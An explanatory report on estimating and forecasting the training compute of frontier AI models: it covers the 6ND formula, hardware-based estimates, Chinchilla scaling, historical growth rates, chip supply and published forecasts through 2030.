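# Forecasting the compute available for AI training and the data needed to use it efficiently

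## What is training compute, and why does more of it call for more data?

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Its unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The totals are so large that people write them in powers of ten, so 1e24 FLOP means a 1 followed by 24 zeros. Forecasters try to predict how much compute the largest training runs will use, partly because more compute has so far been associated with more capable models, and partly because compute depends on things they can count, such as chips, electricity and money. Language models train by processing text, and larger runs can make good use of more of it, so a forecast of compute leads to a forecast of the data needed.

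The European Union's AI Act also uses training compute. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and so may pose systemic risks, if its training took more than 1e25 FLOP. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) defend the measure because developers can estimate it before training begins, outsiders can check it, and it rises with cost. They also warn that the link between training compute and capability has weakened, since some newer systems gain ability from extra computation when answering a question.

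### What a training run computes

A language model is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters (N). Its input is text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In one well-known dataset of web pages, 16.2 billion words became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual next token. A loss of 3 corresponds to a typical probability of about 5%, and a loss of 2 to about 14%. Training adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss.

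D is the number of tokens processed in training. Each run through the dataset is called a pass. A second pass through the same dataset doubles D but adds no unique tokens.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, worked out what one token costs in a transformer, the design behind most large language models. Nearly all the work is matrix multiplication, in which each parameter multiplies an incoming number and the product joins a running sum. That makes one multiplication and one addition, so the forward pass, which produces the prediction, takes about 2N FLOP per token. The backward pass then calculates how a small change in each parameter would alter the loss. For every matrix multiplication in the forward pass it needs two, one to carry the error back to the layer below and one to find the correction for the layer's own parameters, which comes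 to about 4N. The total is 6N FLOP per token, and over the whole run

C ≈ 6ND.

We can check the short formula against Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. The formula gives 5.0e23 FLOP, while *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) gives 5.76e23. The formula's estimate is about an eighth lower, which hardly matters for forecasting.

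The formula leaves out the work a transformer does to compare each token with the earlier tokens in its context, which involves no parameters. According to Kaplan and colleagues' expressions, this adds a fraction equal to the context length divided by twelve times the model's width (how many numbers represent each token). For a model as wide as Gopher, at 16,384, a context of 1,024 tokens adds about 0.5%, but one of 100,000 tokens would add about 50%, unless the design reduces this work. In a mixture of experts, where each token passes through only some of the parameters, N has to mean those active parameters. For small models, it also matters whether N includes the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan and colleagues left them out, while Hoffmann and colleagues counted them.

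### From chips and days to FLOP

One can also count the same total from the hardware, without knowing anything about the model:

C = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds of training.

Utilisation is the share of peak speed the run achieves. Chips lose time when they wait for numbers to arrive from memory or other chips, and when equipment fails. Because data centers hold many types of chip, analysts count chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. An H100 can do about 1e15 FLOP per second at 16-bit precision (each number uses 16 binary digits).

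Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI development, put the largest known AI data center at 1.5 million H100-equivalents in November 2026. This is Colossus 2, which the company SpaceXAI runs in Memphis, Tennessee. Suppose that a developer gave the whole site to one training run for 100 days, at 40% utilisation:

- Peak speed is 1.5 million × 1e15 = 1.5e21 FLOP per second.
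- At 40% utilisation, the useful speed is 6e20 FLOP per second.
- A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the run comes to 5.2e27 FLOP, or about 5e27.

That is about 9,000 times the compute that went into Gopher.

Utilisation is the least certain figure here. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of AI development, also assumes 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume only 15% to 35% for the main phase of training on the H800. This chip is a version of the H100 with the same peak speed but slower connections. A range of 15% to 35% would put the result between 1.9e27 and 4.5e27 FLOP.

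Training at lower precision could instead increase the compute available. Epoch AI calculates H100-equivalents from peak speeds at 8-bit precision, where an H100 performs nearly 2e15 operations per second, so a developer able to train entirely at 8 bits might get up to twice as many FLOP from the same site than at 16 bits. The conversion to a 16-bit figure will also be inaccurate for chips that gain unusually much or little from the lower precision. Estimates of this kind are probably accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is tolerable for a quantity that has been growing several-fold a year.

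### Spending compute on parameters or on tokens

The hardware fixes C, and C = 6ND then fixes the product of N and D. It leaves open how to divide the compute between them. The run above could train any of these models:

| Parameters | Tokens the run could process | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 100 billion | 8,600 trillion | 86,000 |
| 1 trillion | 860 trillion | 860 |
| 10 trillion | 86 trillion | 8.6 |
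| 100 trillion | 8.6 trillion | 0.086 |

All four would cost the same, but they would not be equally good. Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss as a sum of three parts:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β.

E is the loss that no model can remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a limited number of tokens. A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers fit to experiments. More data shrinks only the D term, so once that term is much smaller than the N term, further tokens barely reduce the loss. Likewise, adding parameters without adding data barely helps once the N term is much smaller than the D term.

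An earlier formula from Kaplan and colleagues has a different form but leads to the same conclusion. With their published constants, it predicts a loss of 3.34 for a model of 100 million parameters trained on a dataset of 200 million tokens. The predicted loss falls to 2.94 with 2 billion tokens and 2.84 with 20 billion, and would be 2.83 with unlimited data. If the dataset stays at 2 billion tokens and the model grows instead, the predicted loss falls from 2.94 but cannot go below 2.64. The exact values are specific to one dataset and one way of splitting text into tokens, so only the pattern applies to other models.

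If both extremes are wasteful, the best use of a fixed budget should lie between them. To find that point, Hoffmann and colleagues chose nine compute budgets between 6e18 and 3e21 FLOP and trained models of many sizes within each, giving the smaller models more tokens so that every run in a budget used the same compute. When they plotted final loss against model size, each budget produced a U-shaped curve. Models to the left of the minimum were too small to benefit from all the text they processed, and models to the right were too large for the few tokens the budget allowed.

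They then tried it at full scale by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same compute as Gopher but a quarter of the parameters (70 billion) and more than four times the tokens (1.4 trillion). On MMLU, a test of exam-style questions across 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%. The comparison is imperfect because the team also changed the optimiser, the procedure that updates the parameters, and because it involves only two large runs. But Chinchilla did better on nearly every task they tried, and Gopher had been too large for the amount of text it was trained on.

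A compute budget therefore sets how much data a developer can use well. With too few tokens, much of the compute goes into an oversized model. Text beyond what the budget can process doesn't help either. In the table, a developer training the 10-trillion-parameter model can process 86 trillion tokens, so if it owned 1,000 trillion, more than nine-tenths would go unused. It could use more of them by training a smaller model, but past a certain point the reduction in model size hurts performance more than the extra text helps. As the budget grows, the best model size and dataset size both increase. Hoffmann and colleagues' results suggest a balance of roughly 20 tokens per parameter, which for this budget means a model with between 1 trillion and 10 trillion parameters.

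### Whose compute, and for what

The 5e27 FLOP in the worked example is a capacity, not a prediction of what somebody will train. Public discussion of AI compute often confuses the two. Forecasts need to distinguish four quantities: the world's AI chips, one developer's share of them, the part available for a single run, and the amount the developer chooses to use.

The world's stock of AI chips is by far the largest. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents of AI chips by the end of 2025. About 16 million of these were running by then if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

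No developer has more than a modest part of that. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives a median estimate of 1.74 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. That is 10% to 15% of the operating stock, and the five best-supplied developers together probably had less than half. These figures describe the compute a developer uses, which can differ greatly from what it or its parent company owns. OpenAI owns very little of its hardware and rents the rest from cloud companies. Google owned around 5 million H100-equivalents, but its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, used perhaps 1.6 million. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* attributes the difference to Google renting much of its capacity to other firms or using it for other internal work.

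The compute available for one run is smaller still. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between R&D and inference (running finished models for customers). Most of the R&D half probably did not go into the final training runs of released models. Denain and Wu estimate that such runs accounted for 9.6% of research compute spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies, over roughly the year to mid- or late 2025. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training text generated by AI models) and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample. The shares also measure spending over a year, so a three-month run can occupy much more than a tenth of a developer's chips while it lasts.

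Training runs also face a physical limit because their chips have to exchange results continually. Epoch AI cautions that a data center might not serve as one training cluster even if a network connects all its servers. Developers can also link several sites into one cluster, though this is still uncommon. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, the coding-software company Cursor, and the AI developer Anthropic as users of Colossus 2. Giving the entire site to one run for 100 days would mean moving the other users out, so 5e27 FLOP is better read as an upper bound for that site than as a prediction.

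A developer may also train a model with less compute than it has available. OpenAI had usually raised training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* estimates that the newer model took less, even though OpenAI's stock of chips was growing about fourfold a year. Anyone forecasting from chip supply alone would have wrongly expected GPT-5 to use more.

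A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how many FLOP developers will put into their largest training runs in the coming years, and how many tokens runs of that size would need compared with the number that exist. The second estimate depends on the first, because the compute budget determines how many tokens a run can use well. A shortage of data can also limit compute, since a developer that cannot find enough useful data has less reason to pay for a larger run.

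## How fast has training compute grown?

The training compute of frontier language models, the largest of their day, has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's dashboard, updated in November 2026. At that rate it doubles every 5.2 months. An undated Epoch AI summary gives a 90% interval of 4x to 6x for this growth rate. Training costs have risen more slowly than compute, by about 3.5x a year, because each dollar buys more computation than it did the year before. Few leading developers now publish the compute of their training runs, so many of the recent figures are outside estimates, and some are little better than informed guesses.

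### Estimating an undisclosed run

Outsiders can estimate a training run's compute by counting operations, using the numbers of parameters and tokens, or from the hardware, using the number of chips, training time and utilisation. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the documentation for a database of several thousand AI models, has worked examples of both methods. Epoch AI counts operations where it can, because the hardware method usually requires guessing utilisation.

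The first transformer, from 2017, shows how to count training compute. Its forward pass takes about 3.1e8 FLOP per token, and its backward pass takes twice that. Training ran for 300,000 steps of 25,000 tokens each, or 7.5 billion tokens, for a total of 7.0e18 FLOP. The shorter formula C ≈ 6ND gives 9.6e18 FLOP if N includes all 213 million parameters. Most of the difference comes from the embedding parameters, which the model looks up rather than multiplies.

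Epoch AI illustrates the hardware method with ImageGPT, an image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took the equivalent of roughly 2,500 days on a single V100, an older Nvidia chip. It did not state the precision or the utilisation, so the estimate assumes 16-bit precision, at which a V100 can do 1.25e14 FLOP per second, and 30% utilisation. This gives a total of 8.1e21 FLOP. Large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% utilisation, and 50% would raise the total to 1.35e22 FLOP.

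For many closed models, outsiders have neither set of numbers and must rely on whatever else the company reveals. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train, from which Epoch AI inferred between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP. The conversion uses the price of chip time. For example, at $2 an hour, $30 million buys 15 million H100-hours, which yield about 2e25 FLOP at 40% utilisation. Epoch AI had even less information about Claude Opus 4, so it estimated 5e25 to 2e26 FLOP from the likely compute of a smaller Anthropic model.

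Training compute can also be estimated from test scores. Epoch AI takes models whose compute is known, fits a curve relating compute to score on each test, and uses the curves to estimate compute for models whose compute is undisclosed. This works only if developers get about the same ability from a given amount of compute. The estimate would be too high for a developer with better methods.

Epoch AI labels its compute estimates by accuracy, with each label meant as a 90% interval. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 either way, "likely" within a factor of 10, and "speculative" within a factor of about 31. The GPT-4 estimate of 2.1e25 FLOP is speculative because it rests on second-hand reports about the model's hardware and training time. Taken literally, its interval runs from 7e23 to 6.5e26 FLOP. The estimate for Grok 4, the largest known run, also has a weak basis, because Epoch AI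 drew it largely from public statements by the developer, xAI (now SpaceXAI), and called those statements often vague.

### The record since GPT-3

Even errors of this size affect the estimated growth rate less than they affect any single estimate, because compute has grown so much. The table compares Epoch AI's estimates for some of the largest models with the values that steady growth from GPT-3 would have produced by each release date. Epoch AI made the same comparison in 2024 for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.0 Ultra.

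| Model and developer | Release | Estimated FLOP | At 4x a year | At 5x a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, OpenAI | May 2020 | 3.1e23 | 3.1e23 | 3.1e23 |
| PaLM, Google | April 2022 | 2.5e24 | 4.0e24 | 6.1e24 |
| GPT-4, OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | 1.5e25 | 2.8e25 |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Google DeepMind | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | 4.1e25 | 9.0e25 |
| Grok 3, xAI | February 2025 | 3.5e26 | 2.2e26 | 6.2e26 |
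| Grok 4, xAI | July 2025 | 5.0e26 | 3.7e26 | 1.2e27 |

From GPT-3 to Grok 4, training compute rose about 1,600-fold, or 4.2x a year. If the Grok 4 estimate is three times too high, the true rate is 3.4x a year, and if it is three times too low, the rate is 5.3x. An error that grew over the years would also distort the rate, but an error common to all the estimates, such as a utilisation always set a little too high, would cancel out.

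The growth rate between these two models is lower than Epoch AI's 5x partly because the starting point, GPT-3, used nearly three times as much compute as any earlier model in Epoch AI's table. The 5x figure comes from a trend through the top five models at each date, so it depends less on one exceptional model.

### More chips, longer runs and faster chips

Developers have increased compute by using more chips, running them for longer and buying faster ones. Epoch AI fitted a separate trend to each for frontier models since 2018:

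- The number of chips grew 1.69x a year.
- Training time grew 1.53x a year.
- The speed of each chip grew 1.41x a year.

More chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third, and faster chips for a little over a quarter. These shares are calculated from logarithms because the rates multiply. The three rates multiply to 3.6x, somewhat below the 4.2x that Epoch AI measured directly for the same period, because developers disclose different details for different models. When Epoch AI used only models with all three numbers, the product rose to 4.3x.

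Utilisation may have improved as well, by about 1.1x a year, but only 22 models had usable figures and Epoch AI left it out.

Longer training runs are the source of growth least likely to last. Epoch AI found that training time for the largest language models has grown 1.4x a year since 2020, and argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense. If run length had stayed constant and the other factors had grown as they did, training compute would have grown about 3.6x a year instead of 5x.

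### Why published growth rates differ

In *AI and Compute* (2018), the best-known early measurement, Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez reported much faster growth, with compute doubling every 3.4 months, or 11.5x a year. That pace did not last. If it had continued after GPT-3, training GPT-4 would have taken about 3e26 FLOP, roughly fourteen times the estimated amount it used.

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla et al., 2022) found that the training compute of notable models grew about 4x a year from 2010 to 2022. A model counts as notable if, for instance, it set a record on a recognised test or had more than 1,000 citations. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates and got 4.1x. A later Epoch AI update, using 428 models, gives 4.4x in its summary and 4.7x in its statistical results. Release date explains only about 60%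 of the variation in the logarithm of compute across those models, since they include small academic projects as well as the largest commercial ones.

The estimated growth rate depends a good deal on which models are counted. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis found that training compute for notable language models grew 9.5x a year between June 2017 and May 2024. But language models started small and spent the first few years catching up with the largest systems in other fields. GPT-1 took 1.8e19 FLOP in June 2018, and GPT-3 took about 17,000 times as much two years later. Compute grew only 4.5x a year from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Growth among the ten largest language models at each date slowed to roughly 5x a year around mid-2020, which is why Epoch AI's current figure starts in 2020.

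Growth in training compute for frontier models of all kinds had slowed earlier, around 2018. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that researchers had been running experiments far smaller than the available hardware allowed, so they could scale up quickly at first. Beyond about 1e22 FLOP, they needed large dedicated clusters, which take longer to build.

The rate after 2018 also depends on whether one includes two Go-playing systems from 2017, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. Most of their compute went into simulating games to produce training data. Epoch AI got 4.2x a year without them and 3.3x with them, because two huge early runs make later growth look slower. Its newer table lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5e20 FLOP, less than a translation system from the year before, so it would no longer be an outlier. Perhaps the newer figure leaves out the simulated games. Whether to count them is a matter of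 definition, and the same problem arises when a developer uses a large language model to write training data for a smaller one. It is unclear whether the large model's compute belongs in the smaller one's total.

### Has the trend held since 2025?

Estimates up to July 2025 are consistent with training compute growing 4x to 5x a year. Epoch AI acknowledged in May 2026 that data on closed frontier models were limited beyond early 2025. Its table of estimates stops in September 2025, and its undated summary still names Grok 4 as the largest known run. That summary may be out of date, since the largest data center it lists is less than half the size of Colossus 2. To stay on a 5x trend from Grok 4, some developer would have needed to complete a run of about 4e27 FLOP by November 2026. None of these sources includes an estimate for a frontier run from 2026, so the published estimates can't show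 whether anyone did.

The absence of a new record is weak evidence of a slowdown, because records come in jumps. After Gemini 1.0 Ultra, no model in Epoch AI's table used more compute for 14 months, and then Grok 3 used seven times as much. Growth estimates over short periods are also imprecise. Epoch AI estimated that training compute for notable models grew 4.4x a year from February 2022 to May 2024, with a 90% interval from 1.5x to 11.8x.

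GPT-5 is better evidence of a change. It would have needed around 1e27 FLOP for its main phase of training to continue OpenAI's earlier pattern of hundredfold increases, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. It probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI estimates took 2.1e26 FLOP in total.

Epoch AI attributes the drop to a change in where compute was most useful. Most developers had been spending about 100 times as much on pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text, as on post-training, which shapes it for particular tasks. Around September 2024, researchers developed post-training methods for reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. With these methods, a model could reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model that would have cost $200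 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train could be matched by one that cost $20 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data, and it varies from test to test.

That explains how OpenAI could use less compute, but not why it chose to. It could have applied the new methods to GPT-4.5, or post-trained a smaller model until total compute was just as high. Epoch AI argues that post-training at that scale needed more experiments and more high-quality data than OpenAI had time to prepare while Anthropic's models were ahead in coding and customers were waiting for GPT-5.

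If this is right, the slowdown should be temporary. By one estimate, post-training compute grows tenfold every four months. If it started at a hundredth of pretraining compute, it would reach the same level in eight months, and after that any large increase in post-training would make the whole training run larger. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5, though it said a shortage of good training data or tasks could prevent this. Its table of estimates has no entry for GPT-6, so the prediction remains untested.

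GPT-5 also shows that the best models can be different from the largest ones. According to Epoch AI, most state-of-the-art models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Growth of 5x a year would have meant a 56-fold increase. The published trend describes the largest runs, so using it to estimate the compute behind the most capable models of those years gives a figure that is considerably too high.

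### Experiments, final runs and users

OpenAI's supply of chips kept growing while its flagship training run shrank. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023, 386,000 at the end of 2024 and 1.74 million at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, the 2024 fleet could have repeated all of GPT-4.5's training in about 16 days, and the 2025 fleet in under four, so OpenAI had enough chips for a larger final run.

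Much of that capacity went to experiments. Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 may well have taken more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Serving users took a larger share of OpenAI's compute in 2025 than in 2024, leaving about half for research. If final training runs still made up a tenth of research compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total compute.

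Denain and Wu took the research compute budgets of the two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax ($141 million) and Z.ai ($216 million), from stock-market filings and compared them with the estimated training cost of models released about a quarter later. MiniMax's higher share for final runs depends heavily on one poorly documented model in its Hailuo family of video generators. Excluding the whole family lowers the share from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the shares at Z.ai and OpenAI, but this probably overcorrects because the total still includes research spending on Hailuo.

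Experiments tend to leave chips idle more often, between jobs or after failures, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the money. Even so, a developer could make its final runs several times larger without buying more chips if it ran fewer experiments or served fewer users. The world's supply of chips also leaves room for larger runs. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that one frontier run, while under way, occupies about 2.5% of installed AI computing capacity. The largest runs can therefore grow faster than the stock of chips for some years.

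## How do forecasters project future training compute, and how well have they done?

Forecasters project training compute in three main ways. They extrapolate past growth, multiply expected spending by the computation a dollar buys, or estimate how many chips factories can make and how many of those a developer will use for one run. Published forecasts for 2030 range from under 1e28 to 2e29 FLOP. The few checkable forecasts whose target dates have passed were within a factor of seven of the largest known run.

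### Extending the trend

The simplest forecast starts from the largest known run and applies a constant growth rate. If compute grows by a factor g each year, then after t years

C(t) = C(0) × g^t.

Starting from Grok 4, at 5e26 FLOP in July 2025, the results are:

- At 5x a year, 1.3e28 FLOP by July 2027 and 1.6e30 by July 2030.
- At 4x a year, 8e27 by July 2027 and 5.1e29 by July 2030.
- At 2.5x a year, 3.1e27 by July 2027 and 4.9e28 by July 2030.

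The two higher rates match the range of recent growth. The lowest, 2.5x a year, is roughly what would happen if training runs stopped getting longer, because the computing power of the hardware behind frontier runs has grown only about 2.4x a year. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* estimates that these runs could last a year by around 2029 (90% interval: 2026 to 2036) and treats a year as the practical maximum. Developers could compensate for that limit by adding chips faster, so 2.5x is a slow case and not a lower bound.

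After five years, the 5x projection is 32 times the 2.5x projection. An error in the starting value does not compound. If Grok 4 took a third of the estimated compute, every projection falls to a third of its value. The growth rate therefore matters more than the starting estimate over five or ten years, but less over a year or two.

In *AI in 2030*, Epoch AI defends extrapolation as the baseline for forecasting. It argues that forecasters should look at recent growth, investigate its causes, and assume it will continue unless there is an obvious reason why it can't. In September 2025, Epoch forecast that training compute would reach 1e29 FLOP by 2030, 1,000 times that of the leading models at the time. This implies a starting point of about 1e26 FLOP, well below Grok 4's training compute. Starting from Grok 4, compute would reach 1e29 FLOP in late 2028 if it grew 5x a year, or in spring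 2029 if it grew 4x. The forecast is therefore more cautious than the report's 4x to 5x annual growth would suggest.

A year earlier, in August 2024, Epoch AI had examined whether growth of 4x a year was technically possible through 2030, given limits on power, chips, data and communication delays. It concluded that training runs of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030. Such a run would exceed GPT-4 in scale by as much as GPT-4 exceeded GPT-2. The forecast is about what developers could do if they invested hundreds of billions of dollars, so it would not be proved wrong if the largest run in 2030 turned out to be smaller.

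Training compute cannot keep growing 4x a year indefinitely, because the cost of a run would eventually exceed the size of the economy. In *Projecting Compute Trends in Machine Learning* (Epoch AI, 2022), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim and Jaime Sevilla therefore assumed that growth would gradually slow from doubling every 6 months to doubling every 20 months. The slower pace is roughly that of Moore's law, the long-standing tendency of chips to double in computing power about every two years.

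To estimate when this "reversion" would happen, they considered three scenarios for how quickly computation might get cheaper. In the pessimistic scenario, which they gave a weight of 75%, a tenfold fall in cost takes 12 years and the fast trend can last another 8 years. In the middle scenario, weighted 20%, the fall takes 7 years and the trend can last another 12. In the optimistic scenario, weighted 5%, the fall takes 4 years and the trend can last another 18.

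They then simulated 10,000 possible paths, each with its own growth rates and reversion date r. The growth rate at time t is a weighted geometric mean of the fast and slow rates:

g* = g_fast^w × g_slow^(1−w), where w = exp(−(t − 2022)² / 2(r − 2022)²).

The weight w starts at 1 in 2022 and shrinks over time. The researchers say it falls to one half at the reversion date, but their published formula gives 0.61, which would delay the slowdown slightly.

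The median projection for the largest training run was 7.9e25 FLOP in 2025 and 4.7e28 FLOP in 2030. The medians grow 3.6x a year in the late 2020s, 2.4x in the 2030s and 1.9x in the 2040s. Besiroglu and colleagues called these figures projections rather than predictions, since they show what past trends imply if extended naively. The researchers did not forecast spending or prices directly, and cost enters their model only through the date at which growth slows.

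### Multiplying spending by price-performance

Another approach is to forecast the cost of the largest run and multiply it by the number of FLOP a dollar will buy:

C = dollars spent × FLOP per dollar.

Ajeya Cotra used this method in her 2020 "biological anchors" report, a forecast of when AI might transform the economy. She compared the compute that developers could afford each year with the amount that training AI that could do this might need, which she estimated from the brain and from evolution. Her central assumptions were that the most expensive training run of 2025 would cost $1 billion in 2020 dollars and that each dollar would buy 4e17 FLOP, for a total of 4e26 FLOP.

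For the years after 2025, Cotra assumed that the compute a dollar buys would double every 2.5 years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would double every 2 to 2.5 years (published versions of her inputs differ) until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Compute would therefore grow 1.7x to 1.9x a year and reach 6e27 to 9e27 FLOP in 2030. This growth is much slower than the historical trend, mainly because she expected spending to jump by 2025 and rise more gradually afterwards.

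Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) takes a similar approach but measures spending by the purchase price of the training cluster. A cluster costs the same to buy whether a developer trains on it for two months or six, so the length of the run becomes a third factor. In the median scenario, investment in the largest cluster grows about 3x a year and reaches $200 billion by 2030, and training compute grows 4.6x a year. If price-performance improves 1.3x a year, about its historical rate, runs would have to lengthen by nearly 1.2x a year for compute to grow that fast.

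Spending is by far the most uncertain of these factors. In Epoch AI's conservative scenario, developers finish the clusters already under construction but find progress disappointing, and the largest cluster of 2030 costs only $30 billion. In the aggressive scenario, investors expect widespread automation and pay for a $1 trillion cluster, more than thirty times as much. No physical law determines future budgets, so Epoch AI compared its scenarios with the personal forecasts of 13 staff members. It also added up the electricity that all the projected runs would need in 2030, and lowered the investment figures in the median and aggressive scenarios because their totals were unreasonably high.

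CNAS (2024), a security think tank in Washington, also accounted for cost and hardware limits in its projection. It argued that private companies could fund very large increases in training compute without fundamental breakthroughs in chipmaking. Its figure of a million times GPT-4 refers to "effective compute", which counts better algorithms as if they were additional FLOP. Its chart of training compute without that adjustment marks a level 1,000 times that of GPT-4, or about 2e28 FLOP.

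### Counting the chips

A forecaster can instead start from chip factories, as Romeo Dean did in April 2025 for the *Compute Forecast* in AI 2027. He first estimated how quickly chips would improve. He expected the standard Nvidia chip three years after the H100 to be six times as fast but about 2.4 times as large, so computing power per unit of chip area would rise 2.5x in three years, or about 1.35x a year.

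Dean then estimated that the total area of AI chips produced would grow 1.65x a year. He thought manufacturers could each year double their capacity to package chips and make memory for them, but that newer designs would be harder to produce. Multiplying 1.35 by 1.65 gives growth of about 2.25x a year. On this basis he projected the world's stock of AI chips at 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 40 million by the end of 2026 and 100 million by the end of 2027.

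Dean expected the leading developer's share of this stock to rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to about 20% at the end of 2027, or roughly 1.5x a year. The leader's compute would then grow 3.4x a year, considerably faster than the world's. He also assumed that the leader would devote about 40% of its compute to training runs until 2027, when that fraction would begin to fall towards 20%.

In the scenario, a fictional model called Agent-1 trains from July 2025 to February 2026. The leading developer uses 9% of a world stock of 18 million H100-equivalents and devotes 40% of that share, about 650,000, to training. Running them for eight months at 30% utilisation yields 4e27 FLOP. Agent-1's successor, Agent-2, trains from April 2026 to March 2027 and uses 2e28 FLOP. Two further rounds of training in 2027 add 1e28 FLOP each.

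Dean considered the figures on production and on each company's share relatively well informed, but called his estimates of how a company would divide its compute a best guess. His numbers for 2027 also depend on a scenario in which AI systems take over much of AI research.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, combined chip accounting with extrapolation. They found that the total compute used to train notable models had grown 6.3x a year from 2017 to 2023. They averaged this with Dean's 3.4x, giving Dean's figure three times as much weight, and got 4.1x. They acknowledged that the weighting was subjective. Another weakness is that they applied Dean's 3.4x, which describes one leading company, to all AI training and inference. Dean expected the world's total stock of chips to grow only 2.25x a year.

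Kumar and Manning's work is more helpful on how total compute relates to the largest training run. In the data they used, GPT-3 accounted for 46% of the compute used to train notable models in 2020, while the largest model of 2022, Google's Minerva, accounted for only 15% of that year's total. Their forecast lets this share vary between 5% and 50%, so a forecaster who knew the world's total training compute exactly might still be uncertain about the largest run by a factor of ten.

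### The published forecasts

The table lists forecasts that give a date and a number of FLOP. The ranges for Besiroglu and colleagues are the intervals from their simulations. Cotra's figures come from multiplying her inputs.

| Forecast | Made | Method | Target | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Spending × price-performance | 2025 | 4e26 |
| Cotra | 2020 | Spending × price-performance | 2030 | 6e27 to 9e27 |
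| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2022 | Trend with a later slowdown | 2025 | 7.9e25 (2.1e25 to 1.4e26) |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2022 | Trend with a later slowdown | 2030 | 4.7e28 (5.1e26 to 3.0e29) |
| Epoch AI | August 2024 | Trend, checked against physical limits | 2030 | 2e29 (feasible) |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Chip supply | May 2025 | 1e27 |
| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Chip supply | February 2026 | 4e27 |
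| AI 2027 | April 2025 | Chip supply | March 2027 | 2e28 |
| Epoch AI, *AI in 2030* | September 2025 | Trend | 2030 | 1e29 |

Most of the forecasts' target dates have not arrived, and there are no published estimates for 2026 models, so the forecast for February 2026 cannot be checked. The record so far comes mainly from 2025 and from an earlier, well-known prediction that growth was about to slow.

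### The slowdown predicted in 2022

*AI and Compute* (Lohn and Musser, 2022), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), projected what training would cost if compute kept doubling every 3.4 months, the rate Amodei and Hernandez had reported in 2018 under the same title. It estimated that training GPT-3 cost $1.65 million at Google's cloud prices, with chips running at full speed. If the trend continued, a training run would cost over $450 million by the end of 2021. By October 2024, a single run would cost a larger share of GDP than the Apollo program did per year, and by June 2026 it would cost more than the entire GDP of the United States.

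Even if the compute that a dollar buys doubled every two years, a training run would cost as much as US GDP in May 2027, only 11 months later than if prices stayed constant. The trend would also run into the limited supply of chips. By December 2025, one run would need every AI chip in every data center for three years, and a tenfold error in the number of chips would move this date by just a year. Lohn and Musser concluded that the trend would break within two to three years, and perhaps already had.

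They were right about that trend. It implied a training run of 8.6e25 FLOP at the end of 2021, but PaLM, released in April 2022, took about 2.5e24 FLOP.

But compute kept growing quickly after the old trend ended. Lohn and Musser had estimated that a hypothetical GPT-4 with a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-3 would need at least 3.9e25 FLOP and about $200 million. They suggested that OpenAI had turned to adapting GPT-3 for commercial products. Fourteen months after their report, OpenAI released GPT-4, which had used about half the compute they estimated. Anyone who concluded from the report that large increases were nearly over would have been badly wrong. Growth slowed from 11.5x a year to between 4x and 5x, a pace that companies can afford to sustain for several more years.

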